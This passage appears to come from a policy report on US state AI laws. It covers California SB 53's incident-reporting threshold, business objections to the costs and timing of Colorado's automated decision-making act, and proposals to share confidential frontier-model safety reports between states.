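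For the last two cases, the obvious remedy is a lower threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 53, told Pho that leaving out incidents like OpenAI's was a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. A threshold of 50 victims keeps the number of reports manageable, but it also means that a state might not learn about a dangerous weakness until it causes a disaster, even if a smaller event had already revealed it.

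### Cost and disclosure

Businesses still object to Colorado's law in its reduced form. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It asked for at least twelve months, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber considered this too vague to plan around.

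The act lets the attorney general adopt the main rules as late as the day the duties begin, so the complaint about timing is fair. The complaint about cost is weaker than it was in 2024, because the legislature has removed the requirements for assessments and risk programmes. Until 2030, companies also usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue.

The Colorado act's sponsors argue that people who lose a home or a job because of an automated system deserve to know why and to correct mistakes. They say in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that the act protects consumers without being onerous for businesses. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups asked the attorney general for stronger rules.

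The argument over frontier models has been more about disclosure. Developers fear exposing trade secrets and security weaknesses, and the exemptions from public records laws largely meet this concern. Senator Scott Wiener bases his case for compulsory transparency on the advice of experts convened by California's governor, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under this approach companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Critics think the companies got too much in return. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53.

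Confidentiality makes the government's checking more important, because nobody else can do it. Confidentiality also means each state sees only the reports it receives. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Illinois, which has also passed a frontier AI law, could then learn what a developer had told New York, and Colorado could see such reports without passing a frontier law of its own.
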